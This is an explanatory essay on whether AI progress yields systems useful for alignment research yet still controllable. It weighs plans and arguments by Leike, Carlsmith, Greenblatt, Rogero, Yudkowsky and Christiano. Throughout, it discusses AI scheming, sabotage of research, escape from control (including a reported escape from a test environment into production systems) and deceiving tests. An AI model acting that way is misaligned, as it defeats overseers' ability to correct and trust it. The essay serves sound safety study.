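# Whether AI progress passes through a stage where systems are useful for alignment research and still manageable

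## What is the safe-and-useful region, and when does progress cross it?

Alignment research is research on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Researchers study how training shapes a system's goals, how to find out what a trained system will do, and how to supervise work that is too long or difficult for a person to judge. Some of them, including researchers at the largest AI companies, plan to hand much of this work to AI systems. The shortage of alignment researchers might be reason enough, but *AI for AI safety*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, gives a more pressing one. AI systems increasingly do the work of building better AI systems. If that work can use fast AI labour while alignment research has to wait for people, the strongest systems will probably soon advance beyond anyone's ability to make them safe.

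The plan to use AI systems for alignment research needs systems that are strong enough to help but weak enough to manage, and AI progress must provide them for long enough to get the work done. Systems below this range can't do research of any value. A system strong enough to defeat every safeguard around it is already the kind of system that alignment research should have prepared for, and relying on it for that research means trusting it before there are grounds to.

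### Where the plan came from

Jan Leike, then working on alignment at OpenAI, set out the plan in "A minimal viable product for alignment", published in his newsletter, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, on 29 March 2022. In start-ups, a minimal viable product is the simplest version of a product that does the job. Leike thought people might not be able to find a complete solution to alignment unaided, so he proposed the smaller goal of building a system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning the next, more capable one.

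Leike had several reasons for thinking the target modest. The system would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, since machines work faster than people and can try many things in parallel. Judging an idea is often easier than having it, so people could ask for a hundred proposals, or a million, and keep the best. The system also would not need access to the open internet or complete alignment, as long as it sometimes told people something helpful. Leike also identified the main weakness, which is that day-to-day empirical alignment research looks much like other machine-learning research, so a system that can do alignment research can probably speed up other machine-learning research too.

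In the Alignment Forum discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, one reader argued that getting good alignment research out of early AI systems mattered about as much as doing the research oneself. Human research done beforehand is valuable because delegation can fail in many ways, and the reader also thought that working hard at a task is a very good way to learn how to automate it.

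OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023) turned the idea into a company programme. Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, would lead a new team to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use large amounts of computing power to multiply its work. They set a four-year deadline and committed a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI had secured to date. Training methods at the time depended on people rating what a model does. The team argued that these methods would fail for systems much smarter than people, because people cannot reliably rate such systems' work. It planned to use AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems, automate the search for bad behaviour and for its causes inside the model, and deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods would catch them.

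In AXRP's *24* (2023), a podcast interview with Leike from the same month, the host condensed this into two steps: work out how to build a trustworthy human-level alignment researcher, then use it to solve the rest. The plan depends heavily on that researcher being trustworthy. The deadline is mid-2027, and although the team no longer exists (Carlsmith already refers to it as OpenAI's "old" one), the plan has survived. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures*, published in August 2026, describes the purpose of automation as letting safety research keep pace. Leike, who was optimistic in 2022 when it was very uncertain how the technology would develop, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026 that the problem "increasingly looks solvable".

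### Profiles, jaggedness and the path

Discussions of AI progress often treat capability as a single quantity that increases. In her conference talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner cites a well-known chart by Leopold Aschenbrenner as the purest example. Its vertical axis runs from preschooler through smart high-schooler to automated AI researcher, with a straight line rising through all of them. On such a chart, a system can do alignment research once it is far enough up the line. Because the chart has only one measure of ability, it can't show whether a system will become good at research before it becomes good at breaking out of a data centre.

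A *capability profile* lists a system's levels across many abilities. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) profiles 15 language models and defines a model's level on an ability as the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. This level depends only on the model's own answers, so adding a stronger model to the comparison does not change it. A *time horizon* is similarly the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need.

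*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores AI systems on ten broad abilities taken from the psychology of human intelligence. Each ability counts for a tenth of the total, and 100% is the level of a well-educated adult. The table gives the paper's scores for two OpenAI models. Newer systems have since overtaken both, and the scores are included only to show what a profile looks like.

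| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 6 |
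| Speed | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 27 | 57 | 30 |

*Jaggedness* is unevenness in a system's abilities compared with a human's, with strength in some tasks and weakness in others that seem no harder. GPT-5, for instance, got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, a combination one would not expect in a person. Toner gives the example of a set of models from 2024 that correctly answered about half of a collection of doctoral-level science questions but struggled to say whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. She traces the word to a study that Ethan Mollick co-authored. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes that study as a field experiment with management consultants, in which AI substantially improved their performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar.

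Jaggedness has persisted. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (August 2026) gives several current systems the same battery of tests and finds them strongest in factual memory, language and social understanding, and weakest in planning actions, instrumental reasoning and keeping track of objects out of sight. The systems differ more in overall ability than in their pattern of strengths and weaknesses. These details are tentative because, as *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) notes, systematic measurement of jaggedness is at an early stage, and different batteries divide ability in different ways.

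The *path* is the sequence of capability profiles that the strongest systems have over time. The GPT-4 and GPT-5 columns are two points on it, and the last column of the table shows the change between them, which is seven points in reasoning, six each in mathematics and hearing, and zero in three of the ten abilities. Toner advises worrying less about where such a sequence ends and more about the order in which abilities arrive and the time between them. Someone may be quite sure that AI systems will one day do everything better than people and still not know whether they will be good at alignment research a year before they are dangerous or a year after.

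### The two boundaries

The *usefulness threshold* is the level of research-relevant ability above which a system substantially speeds up alignment research. How much speedup counts as substantial is a choice. When Carlsmith wrote his essay, AI systems were already giving some help by labelling the parts of neural networks, rating outputs during training and checking other models' reasoning for signs of cheating. He reserves his threshold for systems that could *radically* improve people's ability to make AI safe. OpenAI's team aimed for roughly the level of a human researcher. A lower threshold makes the safe-and-useful region wider, but reaching that region then brings less benefit.

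The experiment Anthropic reported in August shows how hard it is to say which side of the threshold a given system is on. Claude took on ten kinds of alignment failure, such as deception and sycophancy, one at a time. It searched the literature, proposed methods and data, and trained models. For all ten, it found a fix that improved the benchmark scores without degrading the model's other capabilities, and the fixes Anthropic tested did better than ideas from experienced researchers. This is real research help, but each failure came with a benchmark whose score rose when the method worked, and Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging". A system can therefore be well above the threshold for alignment problems that have such benchmarks while still being below it for the rest.

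A system above the usefulness threshold is useful only to people who know how to elicit its abilities. *Elicitation* means getting a model to show or use the full ability it has, and it can fail. If nobody can tell good alignment research from research that only seems plausible, nobody can train or prompt a model to produce the good kind.

The *manageability limit* is the level of dangerous ability above which existing safeguards no longer suffice to prevent catastrophe. The limit depends on the safeguards, so the same model may be manageable in a sealed and closely watched facility and unmanageable on the open internet. The if-then commitments described in a primer by the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, also tie ability to safeguards. If a model has a given capability, the protections that would make that capability tolerable must be in place, and the developer delays if they are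 not. The commitments don't set a level of ability at which development must stop permanently.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument a developer might give that its system will not cause a catastrophe. The system may be unable to cause one, control measures may be strong enough to stop it, or it may be trustworthy even though it could cause one despite controls. The fourth applies to much more powerful systems, for which people may have to rely on AI advisors whose credibility they have established. Better controls raise the limit on safe capability under the control argument, but not under the inability argument.

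Developers can raise the limit by monitoring their models better and restricting what the models can reach. They can also make the outside world harder for a rogue AI to attack, by repairing vulnerable software and preparing for engineered diseases. Carlsmith, who calls such efforts countermeasures, points out that AI labour can help with them too, so some of the time spent near the limit can go into raising it. The limit can also turn out to be lower than people believed. According to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, OpenAI's own models got out of a controlled testing environment and into another company's production systems, so the safeguards were weaker in practice than on paper. The alignment researcher John Wentworth had made the general point in a comment on Carlsmith's essay. He wrote that the strongest AI a company could deploy safely if it did everything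 right is much stronger than the strongest it can deploy safely given how companies actually behave. Any estimate of the manageability limit has to be based on that actual behaviour.

A rising limit also doesn't settle anything if danger rises faster. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, a blog post from March 2026, says that models are becoming better aligned by several measures as they become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. This is its author's intuition, and the graphs don't plot real data. Nobody has yet measured the two rates on a common scale.

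The *safe-and-useful region* is the set of all capability profiles above the usefulness threshold and below the manageability limit. Carlsmith calls nearly the same thing the "sweet spot". Beyond it he places a "spicy zone", where AI systems could disempower humanity and people rely on them to choose not to. Leaving the region makes safety depend on the systems' motives, but doesn't by itself mean catastrophe. Safety then requires that the systems not be *scheming*, which means pretending to be aligned while pursuing other goals. A developer may have good evidence about those motives by then, but only if it has used its time well. With that evidence, it may even be ready for *deference*, which means letting AI systems do nearly all safety research and strategy without humans being able to check the work.

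### The condition, and four ways to fail it

Let *u* be the date on which the strongest system first passes the usefulness threshold, and *m* the date on which the strongest system first passes the manageability limit. The condition is then that a useful system must arrive before an unmanageable one:

*u* < *m*

The *time in the region*, *m* − *u*, is how long the strongest systems stay between the two boundaries. If it is negative, its size is how long the world has unmanageable systems that are not yet useful for alignment research. Using this formula means assuming that abilities do not decline from one leading system to the next, and that the limit of manageability at date *m* reflects any safeguards people have added by then.

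In 2022, Tamsin Leake discussed the order in which an improving AI might reach several points: working out difficult mathematics, escaping from its environment, influencing events, gaining a decisive strategic advantage (after which nobody can switch it off or change its goals), and becoming able to destroy the world. Leake distinguished reaching one point "before" another from reaching it "long before" or "at about the same time", and let "long" mean more than a day or more than a year, depending on the case. If an AI can do the mathematics long before it can escape, people can ask it questions and still have time to act on the answers. If it becomes able to escape and to destroy the world at about the same time, as Leake expected, there may be nothing useful to do after an escape. The plan to automate alignment research requires at least that AI can do the research before it becomes unmanageable,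 and for the plan to work, the gap must be long enough to complete the research.

Lauro Langosco argued that many alignment proposals work only if AI systems reach certain thresholds in a particular order. His list, which he introduced as rambling, included the ability to deceive trainers, the ability to break containment, awareness of its own situation, the level at which methods for inspecting a model's insides stop working, and being capable enough to help people out of the dangerous period. Most proposals become easier the earlier this last threshold comes relative to the others. Langosco added that almost any alignment method works only within a certain range of capability. Too much capability breaks it, for instance because the model reflects on its goals and notices where they conflict with its makers'. With too little, the method is fragile, and small improvements in the model or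 unfamiliar inputs undo it, so a weak system can still behave badly, though it is less able to do harm.

The condition can fail in four ways, each with a different remedy. First, the region may be *empty*, because the abilities that make a good alignment researcher already include the ones that make a system uncontrollable. Researchers dispute whether this is so. If it is, only better safeguards, or a way of getting help from weaker systems, could open the region. Second, systems in the region may be possible but *never built*, because the abilities that companies train for first are the dangerous ones. The remedy is to change the mix of abilities. Third, progress may *cross the region too fast* for anyone to finish a research project there, in which case the remedy is to slow down. Fourth, because developers release models one at a time, the frontier may *jump over the region* between one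 model and the next, and the remedy is to make the steps between models smaller.

Carlsmith's list of worries is a little different. He considers that there may be no sweet spot, that progress may pass through it too quickly, and that people may fail to elicit the abilities of the systems in it. He does not distinguish between the region not existing and progress bypassing it. His toy model could not make that distinction because, as he says, it has a single axis of capability, and progress along a single axis has to pass through every point on the way. Progress can miss an existing region only if there are two or more axes. His worry about elicitation is that people could reach the region and still waste their time in it.

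### An invented example with two axes

Some arithmetic with invented numbers shows how these failures are related.

Let research ability *R* and dangerous ability *D* each run from 0 to 100, and suppose a system is useful when *R* is at least 60 and manageable when *D* is at most 50. The safe-and-useful region is where both conditions hold. If the two abilities rise in a fixed proportion, *D* = *kR*, progress enters the region at *R* = 60, provided *D* is no more than 50 by then, and leaves it when *D* passes 50, at *R* = 50/*k*. The region therefore covers 50/*k* − 60 points of research ability, and dividing that by the points gained per year gives the time spent in it.

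If *k* = 0.6, a system with *R* = 60 has *D* = 36, well below the limit, and *D* stays below the limit until *R* reaches 83.3. If research ability grows by 10 points a year, the strongest systems spend 2.3 years in the region. At 40 points a year, they spend 7 months there. The region and the path are the same in both cases, but 2.3 years is enough time for several rounds of experiments, each building on the last, and 7 months may not be.

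Now suppose *D* = *R*. The path misses the region because it reaches the manageability limit at *R* = 50, before the usefulness threshold at *R* = 60. At 10 points a year, an unmanageable system arrives a year before a useful one. The region still contains possible systems, such as one with *R* = 70 and *D* = 30, but someone would have to know how to make one. The region would be empty only if something ruled out all such systems, such as a law that any system's *D* is at least its *R* minus 5. The least dangerous system with *R* = 60 would then have *D* = 55, which is over the limit, and no choice of training mix could help.

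In the intermediate case, *D* = 0.8*R*, the path is inside the region only from *R* = 60 to 62.5, which lasts 3 months at 10 points a year. If better safeguards raise the manageability limit by a fifth, from 50 to 60, the path stays inside until *R* = 75, which makes the stay six times as long (15 points instead of 2.5). The same improvement lengthens the stay on the path with *k* = 0.6 from 23.3 points to 40, which is less than double.

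| Relation | Limit on *D* | Points of *R* a year | Inside the region | Time in the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *D* = 0.6*R* | 50 | 10 | *R* = 60 to 83.3 | 2.3 years |
| *D* = 0.6*R* | 50 | 40 | *R* = 60 to 83.3 | 7 months |
| *D* = 0.8*R* | 50 | 10 | *R* = 60 to 62.5 | 3 months |
| *D* = 0.8*R* | 60 | 10 | *R* = 60 to 75 | 18 months |
| *D* = *R* | 50 | any | never | none |
| *D* = 0.6*R*, models only at *R* = 50 and 90 | 50 | – | never | none |

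This sensitivity also makes it hard to predict whether the path will enter the region. With the limit at 50, it does so only if *k* is below 0.83. Someone who measures *k* as 0.8, give or take 0.05, can't tell whether the path will spend eight months in the region or miss it completely. Near the corner, a small error in measuring ability can lead to the wrong conclusion about whether the plan can work, and real measurements of either ability are much less precise than in this example.

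Safeguards may also keep improving while the strongest systems are in the region. On the path with *k* = 0.6, at 10 points of *R* a year, *D* starts 14 points below the limit and the gap shrinks by 6 points a year. If people raise the limit by 2 points a year, the gap shrinks by only 4, and the stay lengthens from 2.3 years to 3.5. If they can raise it by 6, the path never leaves the region. But at 40 points of *R* a year, *D* grows by 24 points a year, and raising the limit by 2 points a year adds less than three weeks. Human-paced work on safeguards therefore helps a great deal when progress is slow but hardly at all when it is fast. This illustrates Carlsmith's argument for AI labour, that if AI speeds up the growth of *D*, it should also speed up the growth of the limit.

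The last failure can happen on the same line if the models are too far apart. Keep *D* = 0.6*R*, and suppose that developers produce one model at *R* = 50 and the next at *R* = 90. The first is manageable, with *D* = 30, but it is not useful. The second is very useful, but its *D* of 54 is over the limit. Between them, the line is inside the region for more than 23 points of *R*, but no model is. A model at *R* = 70 would have been inside it. If the 40-point steps started from a random place, the chance of a model landing inside the region would be 23.3 in 40, or about 58%. On the path with *k* = 0.8, it would be 6%.

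### What two axes leave out

Research ability and danger each have several components, though the example treats each as a single thing. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) lists capabilities that should trigger precautions, including a dramatic boost to the cyber operations of a moderately resourced state, much faster discovery of new software vulnerabilities, and the automation of AI research itself. Leike wrote in 2023 about another, a model's ability to steal its own weights (the numbers that make it up) and run elsewhere. A system may be advanced in one of these capabilities and lack the others.

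Averages can then be badly misleading. Suppose alignment research needs three abilities: running experiments, which arrives in year 1, having worthwhile ideas, in year 2, and judging results, in year 5. Suppose also that dangerous cyber ability arrives in year 4 and dangerous biological ability in year 8. The average dates suggest a useful system before the end of year 3 and an unmanageable one in year 6, over three years later. But a system can't do research unaided until it has all three research abilities, in year 5, while a catastrophe may need only one dangerous ability, and the first arrives in year 4. Systems could therefore become unmanageable a year before they can do research unaided. Jaggedness generally has this effect because it spreads out the dates, which delays the last ability needed for research and brings forward the first dangerous one.

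People can widen the safe-and-useful region from both sides. If human researchers do the judging, the remaining research abilities are in place by year 2, two years before the cyber danger. Toner expects such combinations of human and machine to matter for a long time for this reason. If safeguards hold against the cyber ability in particular, the limit moves to year 8. Some catastrophes will also need several dangerous abilities at once. A single score for *D* cannot represent any of these factors.

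The two axes are also not independent, although the chart makes any pair of values look possible. The Carnegie list counts the automation of AI research as dangerous, and alignment research is largely AI research, as Leike warned at the start. At least one ability therefore belongs on both axes, and progress in it makes a system both more useful and more dangerous. People can measure how far the other abilities rise together.

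The chart also leaves out what a system is inclined to do and how many copies of it are running. Two systems with identical profiles may differ in whether they scheme, and on the argument from trustworthiness, one that does not scheme can be safe well above the manageability limit. Copies matter because research output depends on computing power as well as talent (hence OpenAI's fifth), as does the damage a system could do. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), from the same blog as the fake graphs, raises a related objection to the idea of a safe interval for research. It predicts no clear gap between AI that can do expert-level machine-learning research on its own and the deployment of powerful agents at scale. It also argues that safety will need many layers of imperfect defence, with much of that work coming after deployment, rather than a brilliant insight that an AI scientist might supply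 in the interval. If that is right, time in the region is still useful for building and testing defences, but a short burst of machine research would be worth less than the plan supposes.

Finally, the chart shows only one developer. Wentworth asked whose lines Carlsmith's diagram showed, and Carlsmith agrees that developers differ both in how capable their systems are and in how much capability they can handle safely. One company may have arranged to spend two years in the region, while a competitor with the same models and weaker safeguards leaves it after six months. A catastrophe at the competitor would also harm the first company and everyone else.

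## Does such a region exist?

The safe-and-useful region is empty if every system able to do the research can also defeat the people supervising it. Joe Rogero (2025) thinks this is probably the case. His post, *We won't get AIs smart enough to solve alignment but too dumb to rebel*, is part of *Against Muddling Through*, a LessWrong sequence in which he argues against any plan that relies on AI systems for most of the alignment work.

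Rogero starts from a thought experiment by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI-safety organisation. Greenblatt imagined AI systems that are almost perfectly aligned with their developer's wishes and only just capable enough to outdo the best human experts in AI research, safety research, philosophy and most other digital fields. Rogero thinks such systems would already be very capable. He estimates a roughly 60% chance that they could take over the world if their goals differed from their developer's and they ran at machine speed in very large numbers.

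Rogero is more confident, at over 90%, that a system able to solve alignment would wonder why it should do so. Any set of instructions contains conflicts and ambiguities, too many for a system to ask about each one. To resolve them sensibly, it must be good at understanding and reconciling competing drives, which would probably make it good at understanding its own. Its job is also to spend years of subjective time studying what AI systems want. If its goals differ from people's, he expects it to find out.

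Rogero thinks somewhat weaker systems are no help. He quotes a colleague who expects one of four results from putting slightly superhuman AI to work on alignment. The AI may admit that it is stumped, visibly get nowhere, or be confidently wrong. Or it may understand that helping is against its interests, and then either refuse or sabotage the work and try to escape. A reader asked which result fits Agent-3, a system in the fictional forecast *AI 2027* whose goals are wrong but which isn't plotting against anyone. Rogero said it was confidently wrong, since in the story it tries to align its successor and fails.

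At the end of the post, he gives a 2% chance that AI companies will find and maintain a level at which a system can solve alignment but fails to notice and act on its own misalignment. (One reader gave 11%.) His claim about takeover ability can't justify such a low number by itself, because he leaves a 40% chance that the systems in the thought experiment could not take over. Most of his pessimism must come from his beliefs that a misaligned system will notice its misalignment and stop helping, and that companies would go straight past the region anyway. Of these two beliefs, only the first bears on whether the region exists, so the case that it doesn't exist depends heavily on systems noticing their own misalignment.

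Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood, replied that the collaboration need not end when a system discovers it is misaligned. When he considers how people could get useful research from misaligned systems, he assumes the systems know they are misaligned and looks for ways to restrict what they can access and check what they produce. Researchers call this approach AI control. Rogero answered that he suspected a system smart enough to solve alignment could also escape control, but he left the argument for later.

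Developers can test that suspicion by having a model do alignment research while a separate team does its best to make the same model sabotage the work or escape. If experts rate the research highly and the attacks keep failing, that counts against Rogero's view. Attacks that start to succeed while the research is still mediocre would support it.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano in 2022

Yudkowsky made a version of this argument before the book, in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect AI much smarter than people to kill everyone. He writes that people keep proposing to use AI only for some harmless task, and that these proposals face a "safe-but-useless" trade-off. He argues that the task either requires powerful and therefore dangerous thinking, or does nothing to prevent a rival developer from destroying the world six months later.

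Yudkowsky sets a much higher bar for "useful" than helping with research. He thinks someone must use an AI to perform a "pivotal" act, one strong enough to stop everybody else from building an unaligned AI. His example, which he doesn't advocate, is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI. He offers it as a mild overestimate of the power required. He argues that no AI weak enough to be harmless could do anything on that scale, and that people could not make a strong one safe by checking its plan, because the plan would exploit facts they don't know. He also doesn't expect developers to get the wanted ability without the unwanted ones, just as a system that has learned to drive red cars can also drive blue ones.

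This reasoning depends on the premise that safety must come from a single enormous act, a premise Paul Christiano rejects in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He argues that aligned AI systems can reduce the danger in several ways, none of which has to be decisive. They can advance alignment research, demonstrate convincingly what unaligned systems would do, and take up opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise have used to grow.

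Christiano, an alignment researcher, also disagrees about the order of events. He expects AI systems to contribute in small ways, by generating ideas, finding problems in them and proposing repairs, well before any system can double the pace of AI research. By the time one can, he expects it to greatly speed up alignment research too. He thinks AI systems do research and development much as people do and get gradually better at it, with no threshold at which AI becomes "smart enough to improve itself". He concedes that alignment remains a problem, because if people can't solve it, it isn't obvious why AI systems could. He also says he mostly states his disagreements without arguing for them.

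Events since then favour Christiano on the timing. In Anthropic's August 2026 experiment, Claude gave the modest kind of help that he predicted, and it did so before any catastrophe. But Yudkowsky can accept the result without changing his mind, because he claimed that help from weak systems would not be enough. Progress would count against Christiano only if it were abrupt, with systems going from minor assistance to overpowering people in a single step.

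Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about how much research on weak systems can teach. Yudkowsky guesses that about half the problems of superintelligence will appear only after systems have begun to behave well in order to deceive their makers. Christiano replies that researchers can study deception before then, and that if they solve it, they can go on to study the later problems. If they fail, he argues, the later problems hardly matter. His reply works only if methods that remove deception from weaker models also remove it from stronger ones. Researchers can check this one generation at a time by developing a method on one model and testing it unchanged on the next.

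It is also unclear whether people could recognise good alignment research if an AI produced it. Christiano and Leike expect checking research to be easier than producing it, which Christiano says is true in virtually every field. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argues instead that, without a mature science of AI, it is prohibitively difficult to build an organisation that reliably tells real solutions from fake ones. Each view may be right about a different kind of work. Anyone can rerun an experiment that raises a benchmark score, but a claim that a training method will keep working for systems smarter than any yet built can't be checked that way. Researchers could find out which kinds of work people can check by planting subtle errors in several kinds of alignment papers and counting how many the reviewers catch.

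### Greenblatt's answer

In the comments under Rogero's post, Greenblatt concedes that systems like those he imagined would pose a serious threat and would be hard to control while doing productive work. They could probably take over without becoming any more capable if people deployed them widely, assumed they were aligned and let industry expand for several years. He agrees that they would often come to understand their own drives. He also agrees that, almost by definition, nobody can hand *all* safety work to systems too weak to rebel, since a system in charge of all of it would be in a position to take over.

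Greenblatt does not agree that what a system discovers about itself must be bad news. Rogero had said that misalignment was part of the premise, because people who could make a powerful AI without misaligned goals wouldn't need its help with alignment. But Greenblatt argues that aligning an AI only just good enough to take over the research may be much easier than aligning one vastly smarter than people. People might manage the easier task even if they couldn't do the harder one, which they could then leave to the AI.

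Such a system would need what Greenblatt calls "mundane reflective stability", meaning that it doesn't in practice decide to conspire against people once it understands itself and its options better. He thinks this is probably hard to guarantee, but reasonably likely that systems of this ability won't scheme even if developers make no special effort to prevent it. He thinks such effort would improve the odds.

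In the plan, people keep weaker systems under control and use them to help align the somewhat stronger systems that will later take over from them. The weaker systems can do much of this work, but not all of it. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to the 2025 book, illustrates how much research AI systems might do once they match good researchers. Its example is 10,000 emulations of the most competent and trustworthy researchers, running at ten times human speed, which would do more than 8,000 researcher-years of work every month.

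Simon Lermen, commenting on Rogero's post, doubts that labour is what alignment lacks. He compares the field to an excavation. Enough shovels can clear sand, but he thinks there is probably bedrock underneath, which no amount of human-level labour will get through without breakthroughs by geniuses. If he is right, the usefulness threshold is far above the level of a good researcher, and the region shrinks or disappears. He assumes that the important remaining problems can't be broken into pieces that ordinary experts can solve. That assumption would look doubtful if large amounts of competent AI labour made steady progress on a problem he counts as bedrock, such as guaranteeing that a system accepts correction, and more plausible if thousands of researcher-years produced no progress.

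Greenblatt says his hope depends on no ability needed for research lagging badly behind the rest. If one does, AI systems' other abilities will be far beyond human level by the time they acquire it.

Some invented numbers show what is at stake. Put a top human expert at 100 on every ability. Suppose that a system stands at *G* on everything except one ability that research requires, which trails by *L* points. It can take over the research once *G* − *L* reaches 100, so at

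*G* = 100 + *L*

Suppose also that people know how to align systems up to *G* = 130. If the lag is 10 points, the first system able to take over the research is at 110 on everything else, 20 points below that limit. If the lag is 30, the system is exactly at the limit. If the lag is 60, it is at 160, which is far above human level on this scale, and nobody knows how to align it.

Greenblatt thinks no necessary ability is likely to lag that far behind, especially if developers work on whichever one is weakest. The relevant evidence is how far a model's weakest research ability falls below its general level, and whether that gap shrinks from one generation to the next. GPT-5's gap between mathematics and memory was a worrying example.

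His plan also needs expert-level systems to be appreciably easier to align than much smarter ones. If developers do their best to prevent scheming but keep catching systems at or below expert level doing it, that is strong evidence against this assumption. Good behaviour is much weaker evidence for it because, as Yudkowsky notes, a system that understands its situation can choose its visible outputs in order to deceive. A schemer and an honest system may therefore pass the same tests.

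### What each side means by alignment

Rogero uses "align" to mean giving a system human values in full, so that it would pursue them entirely and would still do so after reflection, and he asked whether Greenblatt meant the same. By human values, Rogero means "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. He believes that aligning even a weak AI in this sense would require understanding minds so deeply that the knowledge would mostly carry over to superintelligence. On that definition, starting with weaker systems saves hardly any work, and waiting for an aligned AI to solve alignment is close to circular.

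Greenblatt meant something much weaker. He wants AI systems somewhat more capable than top experts to robustly pursue the intended aims in practice when people defer to them on safety research. These systems must not scheme, must accept correction, and must really try on open-ended tasks that nobody can check. They don't need to have human values in full.

The two also differ over what counts as "aligned enough". Rogero argues that making a system somewhat better aligned does "basically zero" to make extra capability safe until people have very nearly solved the whole problem, because any misalignment gives the system a reason to seize power. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* instead discusses controlling both the motivations and the options of AI systems well enough to use their labour. On that view, how good a system's motives must be depends on how tightly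 people restrict its options.

One reply to Rogero's next post, *Intent alignment seems incoherent*, offers a still more modest standard. The commenter agrees that people have few settled long-term intentions for an AI to serve, but says an AI can still follow instructions as the person giving them meant them at the time. That may be good enough for a research assistant, which will soon get another instruction, but it isn't enough for a system with a mandate to work out, over months, how people should keep control of the future.

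Even if both sides agreed on definitions, they would still disagree about whether modestly aligned AI can be used to achieve better alignment. Yudkowsky's standard for an acceptable outcome is lenient. He writes that he would accept a powerful AI that did its pivotal task with a less than even chance of killing over a billion people. He and Rogero still expect failure.

Greenblatt returned to the question in 2026, in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*. He hopes for a "Basin of Good Deference", in which the first systems are aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors more so, and each generation does the same for the next. He is fairly confident that something like this basin exists but unsure how easy it is to get into. Given a good start and a small or moderate lead over dangers from elsewhere, perhaps a month, he puts the chance that the systems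 manage the risks at over 90%. That estimate assumes the good start, which is most of the difficulty, and Rogero would say that present methods cannot achieve it. Researchers could test for the basin on a small scale by having models train their successors for several generations and measuring whether alignment improves or decays. Decay would be evidence against Greenblatt's view, but improvement among weak models might not continue among strong ones.

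### Three levels of help

Whether the region exists depends on how much help one wants from it. The table separates assistance, automation of most tasks, and full deference.

| Level of help | What AI systems do | What people keep | What safety depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance | Tasks that people set and check | Choice of problems, judgement of results | Weakness of the systems, and safeguards |
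| Automation of most tasks | Long projects, including most coding and experiments | Strategy, and some questions that are hard to check | Safeguards, with trust on some tasks |
| Full deference | Virtually all research, strategy and development of successors | Authority to correct the systems or shut them down | The systems' motives and judgement |

If "useful" means able to assist with alignment research, the region exists and leading systems have been in it. Rogero told Greenblatt that he didn't think AI systems could make meaningful progress on alignment without catastrophically dangerous competence. Claude's fixes in Anthropic's experiment are hard to reconcile with this, unless "meaningful" refers only to progress on aligning a superintelligence. He may well mean that, but then he has shown nothing about the more modest help that Christiano and Greenblatt have in mind.

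Automating most tasks would be worth much more. If AI systems took over 80% of the hours in a research programme and did that work instantly, the remaining human hours would limit the speedup to a factor of five. At 95% the limit would be twenty. Gains on this scale don't require trusting the systems with everything. Redwood Research describes forms of partial deference in which people rely on AI judgement for some tasks and keep others, such as strategic choices, for themselves. This works only if research can be divided so that an undetected error in the AI's part doesn't spoil the human part. It also needs safeguards that hold against systems able to run long projects on their own. Nobody has shown whether safeguards can do this, and the most direct evidence would come from tests of sabotage and escape on models doing real research.

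Full deference to AI systems falls outside the safe-and-useful region because, on Greenblatt's account, people who defer fully no longer have control. The question for full deference is whether people can align the weakest system capable enough to be deferred to.

Greenblatt wants to hand alignment research over to systems only a little above the necessary minimum, roughly at the level of top human experts, because he expects weaker systems to be less prone to scheming and easier to oversee in training. Waiting for smarter systems also wouldn't save much time. Expert-level systems might already run more than thirty times as fast as people, and the slow part is the months that people need to prepare a safe handover. After that, having a successor that does the work 500 times faster instead of 20 makes little difference to the total time.

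### Whether deference needs an expert's ability to learn

Greenblatt worries that systems only a little above the minimum for this plan may not exist. Human experts are sample-efficient learners, meaning they can pick up a new subject from few examples. Full deference includes work with very little data to learn from, such as deciding strategy in an unprecedented situation, so it may require AI systems that learn as efficiently as top experts.

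But an AI isn't limited to one lifetime of learning, as a person is. Suppose a thousand copies of a system each learn as much from an hour's experience as an expert would. If they run at thirty times human speed and pool what they learn, they gather 30,000 years of experience in a year, or about 82 years a day. They would soon far surpass experts in any field that can supply experience that quickly. A developer who waited for a system with the learning ability that deference requires would therefore already have a very superhuman system, or could turn it into one within weeks.

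Efficient learning would be the worst ability for AI systems to gain last, because it would improve many of their other abilities. A comment on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* describes a similar problem with training data. If developers learn to generate much better general training data, progress might be gradual up to that point and then jump. Developers would then find it hard to stop at a system that can do research on its own but isn't yet much more competent than people.

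In the Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt tentatively doubts that deference needs expert-level learning. AI systems can make up for inefficient learning with more data, and they have other advantages such as speed and numbers. They don't have to excel at every part of the work if their strengths compensate for their weaknesses. He thinks massively speeding up AI research probably doesn't need expert-level learning either, though fully automating that research might.

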